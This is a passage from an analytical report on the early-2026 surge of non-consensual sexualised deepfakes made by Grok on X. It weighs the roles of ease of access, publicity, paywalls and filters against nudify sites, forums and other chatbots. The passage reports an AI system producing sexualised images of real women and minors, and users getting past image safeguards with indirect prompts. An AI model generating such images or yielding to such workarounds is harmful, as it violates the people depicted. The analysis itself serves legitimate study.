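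Most of those exchanges were not image requests. People asked for information in 36.6% of them and asked Grok to check a claim in another 17.8%. The shares Bobek and colleagues give for the other main categories imply that image generation made up at most about 18%. Their examples of it are harmless, such as changing the colour of a car. They classed 0.4% of all prompts as harassment. Someone checking a news story has little reason to ask twice, whereas someone making images may try several versions or several people's photos.

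The evidence best fits a mixture of the two groups. Bouchaud's sample has too many accounts for a handful of determined abusers to explain Grok's image use in general, and the repeat use suggests that a minority accounted for a disproportionate share of it. But Bouchaud did not separately count the users who asked for sexualised images, so the size of each group among them is unknown. Only X could easily find out, by counting each account's requests for such images.

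### How far the images travelled

Many commentators thought that public posting made Grok more harmful than earlier tools. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, told the *Times* that nudify tools had never before had such distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. Nolan reports that researchers thought Grok in effect had a built-in distribution system. The counts above are of images rather than views, so they can't be used to test this directly, but data on ordinary @Grok replies allow a partial test.

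Most of those replies reached few people. Bobek and colleagues found that the median reply appeared on users' screens 44 times and received no likes, reposts or replies. About 80% of prompts were replies in existing threads, where casual readers seldom see them.

*@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) compared Grok with people in the same conversations. It used 182,707 threads from March to early October 2025, with 1.1 million posts by 241,386 users. It excluded the post that started each thread, adjusted for the thread's popularity, and found that Grok's posts received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's.

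Grok's posts in these threads averaged 38.8 likes, although the median reply in the other study had none. The two samples differ, since Migliarini and colleagues excluded the shortest threads, but the most likely explanation is that a few replies become popular and most are hardly seen.

If sexualised images got about as many views as ordinary replies, the typical one did not reach a mass audience. That weakens the claim about distribution for disinformation but much less for harassment, where a few dozen views may be enough to cause harm if they include people who know the person in the photo. The total would still be large, because 3 million images at 44 impressions each would be displayed 132 million times.

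Low reach also limits how far imitation could spread through the replies alone. For a trend to sustain itself, each image has to prompt at least one more on average. If every image had 44 views, one view in 44 would have to lead to a new image, which seems high. The few replies with very large audiences could have prompted much more imitation, as could Musk's own posts and the news coverage. CIR found repeated wording, which imitation would produce, but keyword searches favour similar wording, and CIR thought some of the repetition might be spam or coordinated harassment.

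Sexualised images may spread differently from ordinary replies. Both studies ended before the December button, and most of the conversations they covered were about politics, facts and entertainment. A picture is easier to take in than a paragraph, and one of an undressed woman may attract more attention than a fact-check. But people may be reluctant to like or repost such an image under their own names, so likes and reposts could understate how many people viewed it.

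Public posting also keeps an image available for longer, which a count of early views doesn't capture. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, a week after the sampling period ended. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open it.

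## What changed when access to Grok's image editing changed

X and xAI changed access to Grok's image editing several times in 2025 and early 2026. Each change is a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not control but can use to compare behaviour before and after. The comparisons are rough because the companies did not choose users at random and sometimes changed two things on the same day. Most of the dates below come from the findings of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada.

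| Date | Change | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | @Grok can edit photos as well as generate images | Access, in public replies |
| May 2025 | @Grok starts to decline requests to undress women | Safeguards, in public replies |
| July 2025 | Grok Imagine replaces Aurora | Capability, in all versions of Grok |
| August 2025 | xAI adds a "Spicy Mode" for adult content | Safeguards, on Grok's website |
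| 23–24 December 2025 | "Edit Image" button appears | Friction, for photos that people see on X |
| 31 December 2025 | Musk posts a picture of himself in a bikini | Publicity |
| 8–9 January 2026 | Paywall, and a block on sexualised deepfakes | Friction and safeguards, in public replies |
| 14–15 January 2026 | xAI extends the block to its other services | Safeguards |
| By June 2026 | xAI restricts free image-making on its own site and app | Friction, outside X |

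### Public requests before the button

For about eight months before the button appeared, people had been able to edit other people's photos by tagging @Grok. This was publicly known, and Ding and colleagues cite a May 2025 article by the technology news site 404 Media with the headline "Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X". X introduced the image features for free, with daily limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

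If free and easy access were enough to cause a surge, one should have occurred in the spring of 2025. The refusals after the May article may have prevented one, but they evidently did not last, since simple requests worked again by late December. AI Forensics reports that people increasingly asked @Grok to undress others during 2025 and that these requests escalated throughout December.

The button launched on 23 December, so it cannot have caused a rise that began earlier. AI Forensics gives no numbers for the earlier months, so we can't tell how far requests would have risen without the button. Grok Imagine may have contributed by keeping faces more recognisable. Spicy Mode, which let people make images with full nudity on Grok's website, may also have given Grok a reputation for sexual content.

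### The fourteenfold rise

The best-known measure of the surge compares two periods of nine days. Conger and colleagues report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts of 31 December, and more than 4.4 million between that day and 8 January:

4,400,000 / 311,762 ≈ 14.

The daily average rose from about 35,000 images to about 489,000. Musk had shared a picture of himself in a bikini and one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it.

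The rise is hard to attribute to the button, because the daily average grew at least elevenfold after the button was already available. The earlier period ran from 22 to 30 December, and the button was available for at least the last seven of those days. Even if Grok had posted no images on 22 and 23 December, the other seven days would have averaged only 44,500 images a day, and the next nine days averaged 11 times as many.

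This calculation depends on the launch date. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* says that X presented users with the feature on 29 December. If so, and if Grok posted all 311,762 images on the 29th and 30th, the later rise would be only about threefold. The second assumption is extreme. The earlier launch date also has better support, because the Canadian findings give it and Musk was already urging people to try the feature on 25 December.

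The growth may have started a little before Musk's posts. CCDH put Grok's output at about 4.62 million images between 29 December and 8 January, a period that starts two days earlier than the *Times* count. If the "more than 4.4 million" in the *Times* means between 4.4 and 4.5 million, that leaves 120,000 to 220,000 images for 29 and 30 December, or 60,000 to 110,000 a day, compared with 13,000 to 27,000 a day over the previous week. Subtracting one large estimate from another is risky, especially if they come from different collections, but the result fits the companies' account that they learned of the problem on 28 December.

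The number of public images apparently stayed fairly low for the button's first few days, rose severalfold at the end of the month, and then rose severalfold again. It may still have been growing a week later. NBC News' *Elon Musk's X limits some sexual deepfakes after backlash* reports that Genevieve Oh, who downloaded an hour of Grok's image replies each day, found 6,659 sexualised images in the hour she checked on Monday 5 January and 7,751 on the Wednesday, though two single hours are weak evidence of a trend. Still, a rise spread over two weeks is more consistent with imitation or publicity than with easier access alone.

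### Why this is not the access effect

The count almost certainly leaves out edits made with the button. Conger and colleagues used data on images that the @Grok account had posted. Edits with the button were made on Grok's website, and if a user then posted one on X, it would appear under the user's name, not Grok's. The samples that Bouchaud and CCDH analysed almost certainly leave out these edits too.

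The button could still have raised the count indirectly, if people who saw "Edit Image" on every photo, or saw edited pictures in other people's posts, then tagged @Grok. But the ratio does not measure how much people used the button itself. The button reduced friction more clearly than any other change in the episode, and outsiders have no count of its use.

The ratio also covers images of every kind. Conger and colleagues estimated that 41% of the later images were sexualised images of women, but they had no such estimate for the earlier nine days. Such images rose 14-fold if their earlier share was also 41%, and 58-fold if it was only 10%. Bouchaud's sample does not give a reliable earlier share, because it runs to 1 January. Six of its eight days came before Musk's posts, but volume was so much higher on the last two that most of the images may come from those days.

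Some of the new images were consensual. Indicator found that adult content creators, some of them AI-generated characters, were asking Grok to undress their own pictures to benefit from the attention, and that they accounted for a sizeable part of what was visible. But the Guardian reports that nearly three-quarters of a sample of about 500 posts, collected by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin, requested non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Neither source shows how the proportion of non-consensual requests changed over time.

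Publicity and the count rose at the same time. Musk had announced the editing function in a post on 25 December, but no comparable surge followed. Six days later, he posted examples of a particular use for it. This suggests that the examples mattered more than the announcement, though the later posts may simply have reached more people. The Guardian also describes users coaching one another on prompts and suggesting further changes to Grok's pictures, so people were learning from public threads as well as from Musk.

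Musk's reaction may also have encouraged users. According to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), he at first laughed at the undressed images, and he praised the growth in X's user numbers. On 3 January he warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Oh's hourly figures from the following week show no sign that the warning deterred many people. The honeypot warnings described earlier worked better, but people saw those just before they acted. Many users may also have assumed that a picture of someone in a bikini was legal.

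More people were also using X. Conger and colleagues quote its head of product, Nikita Bier, who said on 6 January that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention Grok's images. They may have attracted some of that traffic, but there was also major news on those days, including the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A larger audience would have meant more requests even if each person had behaved as before.

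Finally, xAI may have weakened its safeguards. Indicator cites a CNN report that the surge followed a meeting where Musk expressed frustration about restrictions on Grok's image and video generation. Virginia alleges in a November 2026 lawsuit that the company removed standard safeguards to attract users, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). If the company did loosen its filters in December, weaker safeguards caused part of the rise.

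Access still mattered. Everyone who saw Musk's picture on X was already using a service where they could request a similar one in a reply. If he had been advertising a separate website, they would have had to visit it, perhaps register, and upload a photo, and many would not have bothered. In the volume formula, publicity raises the number of people who know what a tool can do, and ease raises the share of them who try it, so each increases the other's effect. The 14-fold rise is best read as a rough measure of the effect of publicity and imitation where access is already easy.

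### The paywall

During the night of 8 to 9 January, X restricted image requests in public replies to subscribers. CNN (2026) reports that everyone else who asked @Grok for an image received a message about the restriction and a link to subscribe. A subscription cost $8 a month and required payment details, so the paywall increased the price and the risk of being identified. According to TechSpot, the presumed reasoning was that people X could identify would not make anything they shouldn't.

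Many people were already making images under those conditions. AI Forensics found that verified users, who are mostly subscribers, had made 22% of @Grok's images before the change. Afterwards they made virtually all of them. If the subscribers carried on as before and nobody else signed up, the total should have fallen by 78%. More generally,

volume after / volume before = 0.22u + 0.78s,

where u is the existing subscribers' output as a multiple of what it was before, and s is the share of everyone else's output that continues because they start to pay. The simple case has u = 1 and s = 0, which gives 0.22. If the people behind a tenth of the other images subscribed, the result would be 0.30. If nobody subscribed and existing subscribers halved their use because they had lost interest, it would be 0.11.

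A 78% fall from the average of 489,000 images a day would leave about 108,000, which is still three times the average before Musk's posts. Reports from those days describe the fall only in words. Conger and colleagues say the restriction significantly reduced the number of images. Star Tribune's *Musk's Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash to sexualized deepfakes* noted a clear decline in explicit deepfakes on 9 January. These descriptions would fit a fall of 60% or 90% as well as one of 78%.

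NBC News reported that @Grok seemed largely to have stopped producing sexualised images of identifiable people by that morning. The paywall alone can't explain this, since it should have left about a fifth of those images. A likelier explanation is that xAI also prevented @Grok from answering prompts that would produce sexualised deepfakes, as it told the Canadian commissioner it did on 8 January.

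That block was incomplete at first. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* reports that subscribers could still have @Grok turn photos of women and girls into highly sexual images, which were visible to everyone on X. Because friction and safeguards changed on the same day, the fall in sexualised images does not show the effect of friction alone.

The trend might have ended by itself, but the timing of the decline is better evidence that the companies' measures worked. Indicator predicted that bikini requests would probably fade. However, Oh's hourly count had risen during the same week, and people rarely lose interest in something overnight.

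The total number of images may not have fallen as much as the number from @Grok, because the paywall applied only to public replies. TechSpot confirmed that people without a subscription could still edit photos on X's desktop site, or by pressing and holding a photo in the mobile app, and CNN found that Grok's own website and app were still free. Someone who received the payment message could therefore still edit the same photo for free, but the result would not be published automatically. If people switched to these private routes, the public counts would not include the images they made there.

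The 22% figure can also give a rough estimate of the effect of free access. Assuming that only existing subscribers would have made images if X had required a subscription from the start, free access multiplied the number of public images by about 4.5 (1 / 0.22). This is probably too high for the total across all tools, because some people would have paid or found another way to make the images. It could be too low if free users' images gave subscribers ideas. The estimate also assumes that subscribers and other users asked for sexualised images at similar rates, which nobody outside X has measured.

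### The paywall and the filter compared

A paywall should reduce images of every kind, while a filter should mainly reduce the kind it targets, so the share of sexualised images is a better measure of the filter's effect than the total. AI Forensics found that the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half at the turn of the year to below 10% by 13–14 January.

The paywall could have caused this only if subscribers had made very different requests from other users. If the share among subscribers had been 10% when the overall share was 53%, the share among other users would have been about 65%. There is no evidence in the data of such a wide gap, and Ashley St. Clair said many of the accounts targeting her were verified.

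Other observations point to stronger safeguards. CP24's *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026) cites Copyleaks, which found that Grok was responding to fewer image requests, even from subscribers. Sometimes Grok described a scene without drawing it, or produced a tamer picture that did not show the person in the request.

Most of this fall happened before X announced its filter. On 14 January, X said it had taken technical measures to stop @Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that these applied to subscribers too, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). AI Forensics took its second sample on 13 and 14 January, so the fall it measured must come largely from the block that xAI introduced on 8 January and perhaps refined over the following days. A study that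 treated the announcement as the start of the filter would put much of the filter's effect in the "before" period.

The following table separates the two measures, starting from 100 images. It assumes that the paywall removed all images made by non-subscribers, that subscribers' requests were typical, that blocked requests produced no image, and that the filter did not affect harmless requests. It uses 10% as the final share, although the true figure was somewhat lower.

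| | Minimal attire | Other images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either measure | 53 | 47 | 100 |
| Paywall alone | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Filter alone | 5 | 47 | 52 |
| Both | 1 | 10 | 11 |

On these assumptions, the filter prevented about 90% of the images in minimal attire and the paywall 78%. They differed more in their effect on other images, because the paywall stopped the same share of harmless edits as of abusive ones, while the filter stopped no harmless edits. If Grok produced a more modest picture for every blocked request, the total would remain at 100 and the filter would have prevented 81% of the images in minimal attire, close to the paywall's share.

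The classification may make the filter look more effective than it was. Conger and colleagues found that after 14 January Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still made images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Software looking for minimal attire might miss some of these images, even though the user may have had the same purpose in requesting them and the woman pictured may have objected for the same reason.

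X itself estimated a much smaller improvement. In March 2026 it told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner objected that X had not said what total it had halved. X may have been counting something narrower than people in minimal attire, such as explicit images. It had also begun to search more actively for violations, which would make the number it found fall by less than the true number.

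User reports would be an even poorer measure. By 6 March, X had acted on reports from Canadian users to remove 126 posts that it identified as non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Estimates from other methods were in the millions, so anyone relying on user reports would hardly have noticed the surge.

### Grok's own site and app

Grok's website and app are a natural comparison for the public replies. They belong to the same company and use the same image model, but they allowed more explicit content and kept results private by default. People on X also had to leave the conversation to use them, although the button made this easier. If weak safeguards alone determined the amount of abuse, the website and app should have had more of it than X.

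Similar misuse may have happened in private, but xAI had no reliable count, and outsiders see only what users share. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. It also found deepfakes of politicians and images of people who might be minors. Users had presumably made these conversations accessible through links, so they can't show how common such requests were in private use.

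The international outcry followed the images on X, even though Grok's site had offered full nudity since August. The outcry does not prove that public results caused more abuse, because they also made the abuse easier to see. But X and Grok's site may have attracted different people. Indicator quotes a Telegram user who complained that too many people making requests under women's posts would "destroy grok fakes" and that it "Should be done in private groups". An established abuser might say this about newcomers, though one person's complaint is weak evidence.

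The second half of January could have shown whether those newcomers would accept a little more effort. On 9 January, NBC News tested Grok's app, its website and the Grok tab on X with photos of a consenting person. Without a paid account, NBC got the app to put the person in a more revealing swimsuit and in sexual contexts. xAI says it extended the block to all three on 14 January. But in the following days, WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* found that the app and website could still produce such images, although some users said they could no longer make them.

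For at least several days, @Grok was fairly strict while a free and permissive version remained a click or two away. Use of the website should have risen as abuse in public replies fell if most of the people who had tagged @Grok were determined to get such images, but not if they were mainly curious or joining in with a public joke. xAI's records could probably show which happened, but the company gave the Canadian commissioner no figures on how well its measures had worked on the standalone service.

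xAI later restricted free use of that service too. In response to the commissioner's preliminary findings, it said it had stopped free users from making images and videos in the app's Imagine tab and limited how much they could make in the Chat tab. It said it had also improved its detection of requests to remove or alter clothing. As in January, the limits on free use and the safeguards changed at around the same time, so a fall in abuse would not show which change had caused it.

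### X since the filter

The surge of January 2026 does not seem to have returned. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* summarised a WIRED investigation. Researchers in that investigation said the new filters appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people, and such images had noticeably declined on X. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about the restrictions. Grok was still easy to reach from X, so building it into the platform was not enough on its own to keep abuse at its January level once safeguards improved and publicity faded.

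Abuse continued, but it was smaller in scale or at least less visible. WIRED looked through hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos made without the subjects' consent, some of which had appeared on X days earlier. The people who made them often described what they wanted indirectly instead of using explicit words. This fits the earlier suggestion that safeguards stop casual users more than determined ones.

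xAI has also tried to make abuse riskier for individuals. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports that in July the company sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. A single lawsuit probably does little to raise the chance of being caught, but it might deter users who had never realised that they could face legal action at all.

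The most recent form of the problem involves images that a nudity filter would miss. 404 Media's *Subtlefakes* describes slightly altered pictures of celebrities, such as one in which a red-carpet dress has been made more revealing. The pictures look real, and the accounts that post them get millions of views in total. Some carry Grok's watermark, though 404 Media could not establish where most of them came from. It points out that using a dedicated nudify service usually involves a dubious site or a small fee, whereas the safeguards of mainstream image tools are not so hard to get past if the picture contains no nudity or sexual acts.

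A paywall does little to deter the people who post these images. Almost all of them use verified accounts, and X pays such accounts when their posts attract enough views. For someone who earns money this way, the images may bring in enough to cover the $8 monthly subscription.

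## Similar tools with more steps between user and result

People could also make sexual deepfakes with nudify sites, general chatbots or models on their own computers, or ask someone on a forum to make them. All of these options took more steps than tagging @Grok, so comparing them with Grok might show how much the extra steps matter. But these options also differ from Grok in their safeguards, their audiences and how much of their output outsiders can see.

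### Dedicated nudify sites

Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour from @Grok over 24 hours. For comparison, "the other top five websites for such content" averaged 79 new undressing images an hour in the same period, according to a Bloomberg story republished in The Star as *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

The wording leaves it unclear whether 79 is the total for the five sites or the average for each. Heise's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* and TechSpot treat it as the total. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's X may have become the leading platform for non-consensual deepfakes* says only that specialised websites averaged 79. All three seem to rely on Bloomberg's story, so comparing them doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Grok posted about 85 times as many images as the five sites together if 79 is their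 total, or 17 times as many if it is the average per site, which would be 395 an hour for all five.

A bigger problem is that Oh could not have counted the images that nudify sites delivered privately, so the 79 presumably covers images that people posted where others could see them. Conger and colleagues at The New York Times (2026) reported that Grok's output over a few days surpassed the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites, but this comparison has the same problem because those collections contain only what people chose to publish.

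Traffic suggests roughly how many images the counts miss. ISD found that the ten most popular sites in its survey received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026, or about 75,000 an hour. If those visits had produced only 79 images an hour, fewer than one visit in 900 would have led to an image. That rate is implausibly low, since such sites typically give users their first one to five images free. If one visit in 11 led to an image, the ten sites together would have matched Oh's figure for Grok.

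However, ISD's survey included face-swap tools and general image editors that people can misuse, so many of the visits may have had other purposes. Indicator reports much lower traffic for ten of the leading nudify sites it tracks, with just over 10 million visits in October 2025, or about 13,000 an hour. Those sites would have matched Grok if they produced one image for every two visits, which is possible because one visit can produce several images. Grok clearly produced far more public images, but it may not have produced more images overall.

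These sites were also popular well before Grok's button. The San Francisco City Attorney (2024), who sued the operators of several of them, put their combined traffic at more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. ISD cites a 2023 investigation by the research company Graphika, which found that 34 providers had 24 million unique visitors in one month. The two figures cover sets of sites that differ too much to show a trend. But tens of millions of people evidently accepted the friction, which usually included a price of 10 to 50 cents an image once the free ones ran out.

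Search engines make nudify sites easier to find. A quarter of the visits to ISD's top ten came from unpaid search results. Another 1.3 million came from links on X, during the same three months when Grok's image editing surged. Some people on X therefore still went to a separate site, possibly because the images @Grok posted mostly showed people in underwear or swimwear, whereas nudify sites offer full nudity and keep the result private.

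If people had mainly used Grok in place of nudify sites, traffic to those sites should have fallen in early January and recovered after X restricted the function. ISD combines the three months into one total, which would hide such a dip. Weekly figures for the same sites could show whether traffic dipped.

### Asking other people to make the image

Some people ask strangers for sexual deepfakes instead of using a tool themselves. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studies the Adult Requests board on 4chan, a largely anonymous forum. A requester posts a photo and describes the image they want, and someone with the necessary software may post the result in the same thread. This resembles tagging @Grok, except that a person has to decide to make the image.

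From 27 January to 8 March 2026, Cui and colleagues identified 16,876 requests and matched 3,814 (22.6%) to a response. For requests with a photo, they used face recognition to look for the same person in the sexual deepfakes posted in the same thread. They think the true response rate is higher, because the software misses unclear faces. The method could also produce false matches, for instance if someone had already posted a deepfake of the same person for another reason.

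The people who made the other 13,062 requests had found the board and written down what they wanted, but they still depended on someone else's skill, equipment and willingness. In the volume formula, this dependence lowers the share of attempts that succeed. If a machine had fulfilled every request, 4.4 times as many would have been fulfilled (16,876 / 3,814), without anyone new asking.

Faster responses would probably also have led to more requests, because people seem to ask more when they expect an answer. Cui and colleagues found that requests peaked when the most prolific maker opened new threads, and that active makers had started all five of the busiest threads. Makers may also choose to open threads when the board is already busy. But if faster responses do lead to more requests, 4.4 is too low an estimate of what automation could do.

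On the other hand, some of the unanswered requests may be repeats, and some requesters may have gone on to use a nudify site. It is also unclear why people asked strangers when such sites offer a few images for free. They may not have known about the sites, or may have wanted something harder to make, such as a video. Others may have enjoyed asking in front of an audience, and a faster tool that kept its results private would not satisfy them.

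*It Takes a Forum* found a far lower response rate in a long-running thread on another 4chan board. Between June and November 2025, only 62 of 17,702 requests for images (0.4%) received a direct reply containing one. This measure is stricter because it misses images posted elsewhere in the thread. The rate depends heavily on what counts as a response, but most requests went unanswered on either measure.

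The same study shows that some members learned to make images themselves. Of the 172 named users who posted images, 71 had first taken part in other ways, and 40 of those 71 had already interacted with someone who taught the techniques. Most users were anonymous, so the researchers could not tell how many people with unanswered requests learned to make their own images. An embedded tool removes the need to learn to run the software.

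Ease of use may also affect who gets targeted. About 75% of the requests on the Adult Requests board concerned non-celebrities. Cui and colleagues attribute this partly to newer tools that need only one photo, whereas older methods worked best for people with many photos online. They note that 55.8% of the deepfakes on the board showed non-celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. However, MrDeepFakes, a major source for that research until the site closed in 2025, allowed only celebrity targets, so the difference may be due more to the site's rules than to technology.

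### Models that people run themselves

Running an image model at home takes the most preparation. The user installs an open model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux and adds a small file that adapts it to one person's likeness. Creating that file requires photos of the person, a powerful graphics card and some technical knowledge. After setup, the user can make any number of images, and no company can filter or monitor them.

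*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, found 34,439 of these adapted models tagged "Celebrity" on the model-sharing site Civitai. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. In a smaller set of about 2,100 deepfake models labelled by hand, 96% targeted women.

Not all of these models were for sexual images. Their creators had tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude". These figures probably understate how many were intended for sexual images, because Civitai prohibited sexualised depictions of real people, which gave creators a reason to avoid such tags. Download counts also don't measure how many images people made, since one download could lead to none or to thousands.

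The downloads averaged about 570,000 a month up to the end of 2024. The nudify sites that ISD surveyed a year later, which require no installation, had about 40 million unique visitors a month. The threshold model predicts such a gap if many people want these images but few will go to much trouble to get them. However, the 70-fold difference does not measure the effect of easier access, because a visitor is not equivalent to a download and the figures come from different years.

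Hawkins and colleagues also found that only 2,804 users had uploaded the celebrity models, and that one of them had uploaded 975. Each uploader's models were downloaded about 5,300 times on average. A few skilled people can therefore do the difficult work for a much larger group, even if no company turns that work into a product.

Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out. Flux made better images and was cheaper to adapt, so we can't tell from the jump whether greater capability or lower friction mattered more.

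### ChatGPT and Gemini

Mainstream chatbots make image editing easy for very many people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025), over 130 million users made more than 700 million images in the first week of ChatGPT's new image generator in March 2025. That is 100 million a day, about 200 times Grok's daily average during its nine-day surge on X, yet the visible abuse was far smaller than Grok's.

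Even so, a service with as many users as ChatGPT can seem almost free of abuse and still produce a large amount of it. If one in 500 of ChatGPT's images had been sexualised images of women, it would have matched the 200,000 a day that Conger and colleagues' estimate implies for Grok.

Two experts gave Bloomberg different explanations for Grok's surge. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specialises in online sex crimes, stressed that Grok was free and had a built-in distribution system. Brandie Nonnecke of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation stressed safeguards, and said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were making a good-faith effort to prevent such images while xAI was "more of a free-for-all".

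The bikini edits mentioned earlier show that the safeguards at OpenAI and Google had gaps. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) reports that *WIRED* needed only basic prompts to make such images in its limited tests. OpenAI told *WIRED* that it had loosened some restrictions that year on showing adult bodies in non-sexual situations. ChatGPT refused to change real people's clothing into sexualised attire when Bloomberg tested it a few weeks later. Neither test shows how often such requests succeed. Measuring that would require many attempts with varied wording.

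The behaviour of determined users suggests that safeguards still made a difference. According to *It Takes a Forum*, Grok accounted for 12.9% of image model mentions in the 4chan thread, slightly more than Stable Diffusion, and all of them came before the "Edit Image" button was introduced. The study does not single out ChatGPT or Gemini in the same way. Many people in the thread ran models at home, so a few extra clicks would hardly have deterred them from using a chatbot. On the Adult Requests board, Cui and colleagues saw users get around the restrictions of mainstream services, but only in a few cases.

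Private output could explain much of the difference in what outsiders saw. *WIRED* found one abusive edit because someone had posted it on Reddit, in response to a user who shared a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini. Reddit removed both posts after *WIRED* reported them, and banned the community. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026) cites this case and the Grok requests as examples of the same misuse. But the person who made the Reddit image had to choose to share it, unlike people who tagged @Grok.

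Abuse with private tools does sometimes become public. *It Takes a Forum* cites reports from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023 that students had used nudify tools on classmates, with at least 600 victims. If ChatGPT or Gemini had produced sexual deepfakes on Grok's scale, more victims would probably have come forward. But victims wouldn't know about images that makers kept to themselves, and they often can't tell which tool someone used.

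Outside monitoring was also much weaker, since researchers can't sample private chats as they sampled @Grok's posts. OpenAI and Google can estimate misuse better. OpenAI told *WIRED* that it acts against users who generate explicit deepfakes and may ban their accounts, so it must detect some of them, but its statement included no numbers.

Safeguards probably explain a good part of the difference in how many abusive images people made, though private output and weaker monitoring make it look larger than it is. The public evidence is too limited to show how much each factor contributes. It does show that a company can make image editing easy for over a hundred million people without a visible surge in abuse like the one on X.

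### Meta's feature for using Instagram accounts

In July 2026, Meta briefly offered a function that required even less of users in one respect, since they did not have to find or upload a photo. Its image model Muse Image, launched in the Meta AI assistant on 7 July, let users tag any adult's public Instagram account to include that person in a picture, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*. Meta did not notify people when users included them, and anyone who objected had to opt out.

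Meta withdrew the feature three days later, conceding that it had "missed the mark", according to an update to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026). Neither Meta's announcement nor Axios gives any measurement of misuse. The objections Axios reports were about consent. The advocacy group Public Citizen called the feature an invasion of privacy, the talent agency CAA wanted Meta to ask people's permission first, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised its members to opt out.

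Meta said that built-in protections would prevent sexual, violent or defamatory images of real people. The feature could have tested whether safeguards hold when a platform makes it very easy to use other people's photos, but without a count of misuse, it's unknown whether they did. Neither Meta's decision to withdraw the feature nor three days without a public scandal is evidence of whether people abused it.

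Meta's withdrawal of the feature removed a shortcut, but Muse Image remained free in Meta AI and users could still supply photos themselves. If the filters stayed the same, Meta could compare the number of attempts to sexualise real people, including blocked attempts, before and after 10 July. This would come closer to isolating the effect of friction than any comparison between companies, although three days is a short period and publicity about the feature could distort the result.

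### When several things differ at once

The ratio between the numbers of visible images on two services is the product of three other ratios:

visible images = audience × images per person × share of images that outsiders can see.

The second term depends on safeguards and users' motivation as well as on access. Suppose, with invented figures, that X had ten times the audience of the five sites in Oh's comparison, and that outsiders could see all the images made on X but only one in 100 of those made on the other sites. If the average person made as many images on X as on the other sites, outsiders would see 1,000 times as many from X. A ratio of 85 would then mean that the average person on X made less than a tenth as many images as the average visitor to the other sites. That would be unsurprising, since people visit nudify sites to make such images and most people use X for something else.

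Differences this large between services can still rule out some simple explanations. Nudify sites have millions of visitors, so friction does not stop nearly everyone. ChatGPT's launch produced no visible surge in misuse, so ease of use alone is not enough to cause one. The table below sorts the services by two of the main differences.

| | Weak safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate service** | Nudify sites: heavy traffic, but mostly private output | ChatGPT and Gemini: some abusive edits, total unknown |
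| **Built into a social platform** | @Grok in early January 2026: millions of sexualised images in public | @Grok from mid-January: far fewer such images. Meta's Instagram feature: no measurement |

@Grok is the most informative case of an embedded tool with stronger safeguards, because people kept making requests after the new filters were introduced. ISD searched X for posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance and found more than 428,000 between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. Over half were posted in the roughly two weeks up to 11 January, or about 15,000 or more a day. Grok then appeared to stop complying, but users still posted over 33,000 requests in February and over 15,000 in March.

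The March figure is about 480 requests a day, slightly more than the roughly 410 a day that Cui and colleagues found on a 4chan board devoted to such requests. The searches differed, and some of the requests on X may have been harmless. Still, a mass platform seems to have attracted about as many attempts as a specialised forum, even when the attempts rarely worked. The number on X had by then fallen about 97% from its peak, perhaps because Grok refused, because it now required a subscription, or because the trend had passed.

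The table doesn't establish that a surge requires both weak safeguards and a place on a social platform. Only one case, @Grok in early January, combines the two. @Grok also published its results automatically, and Musk was promoting it to a huge audience. The table would look the same if the surge had depended on the public results or on Musk's posts.

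## What happens when access to a harmful means is made harder

Another test of whether ease of access drives misuse is whether people stop or go elsewhere when an easy route closes. Grok's paywall can't settle this, because xAI strengthened its safeguards at the same time. Studies of suicide and crime prevention have followed people for longer and counted their use of alternatives.

### Domestic gas in Britain

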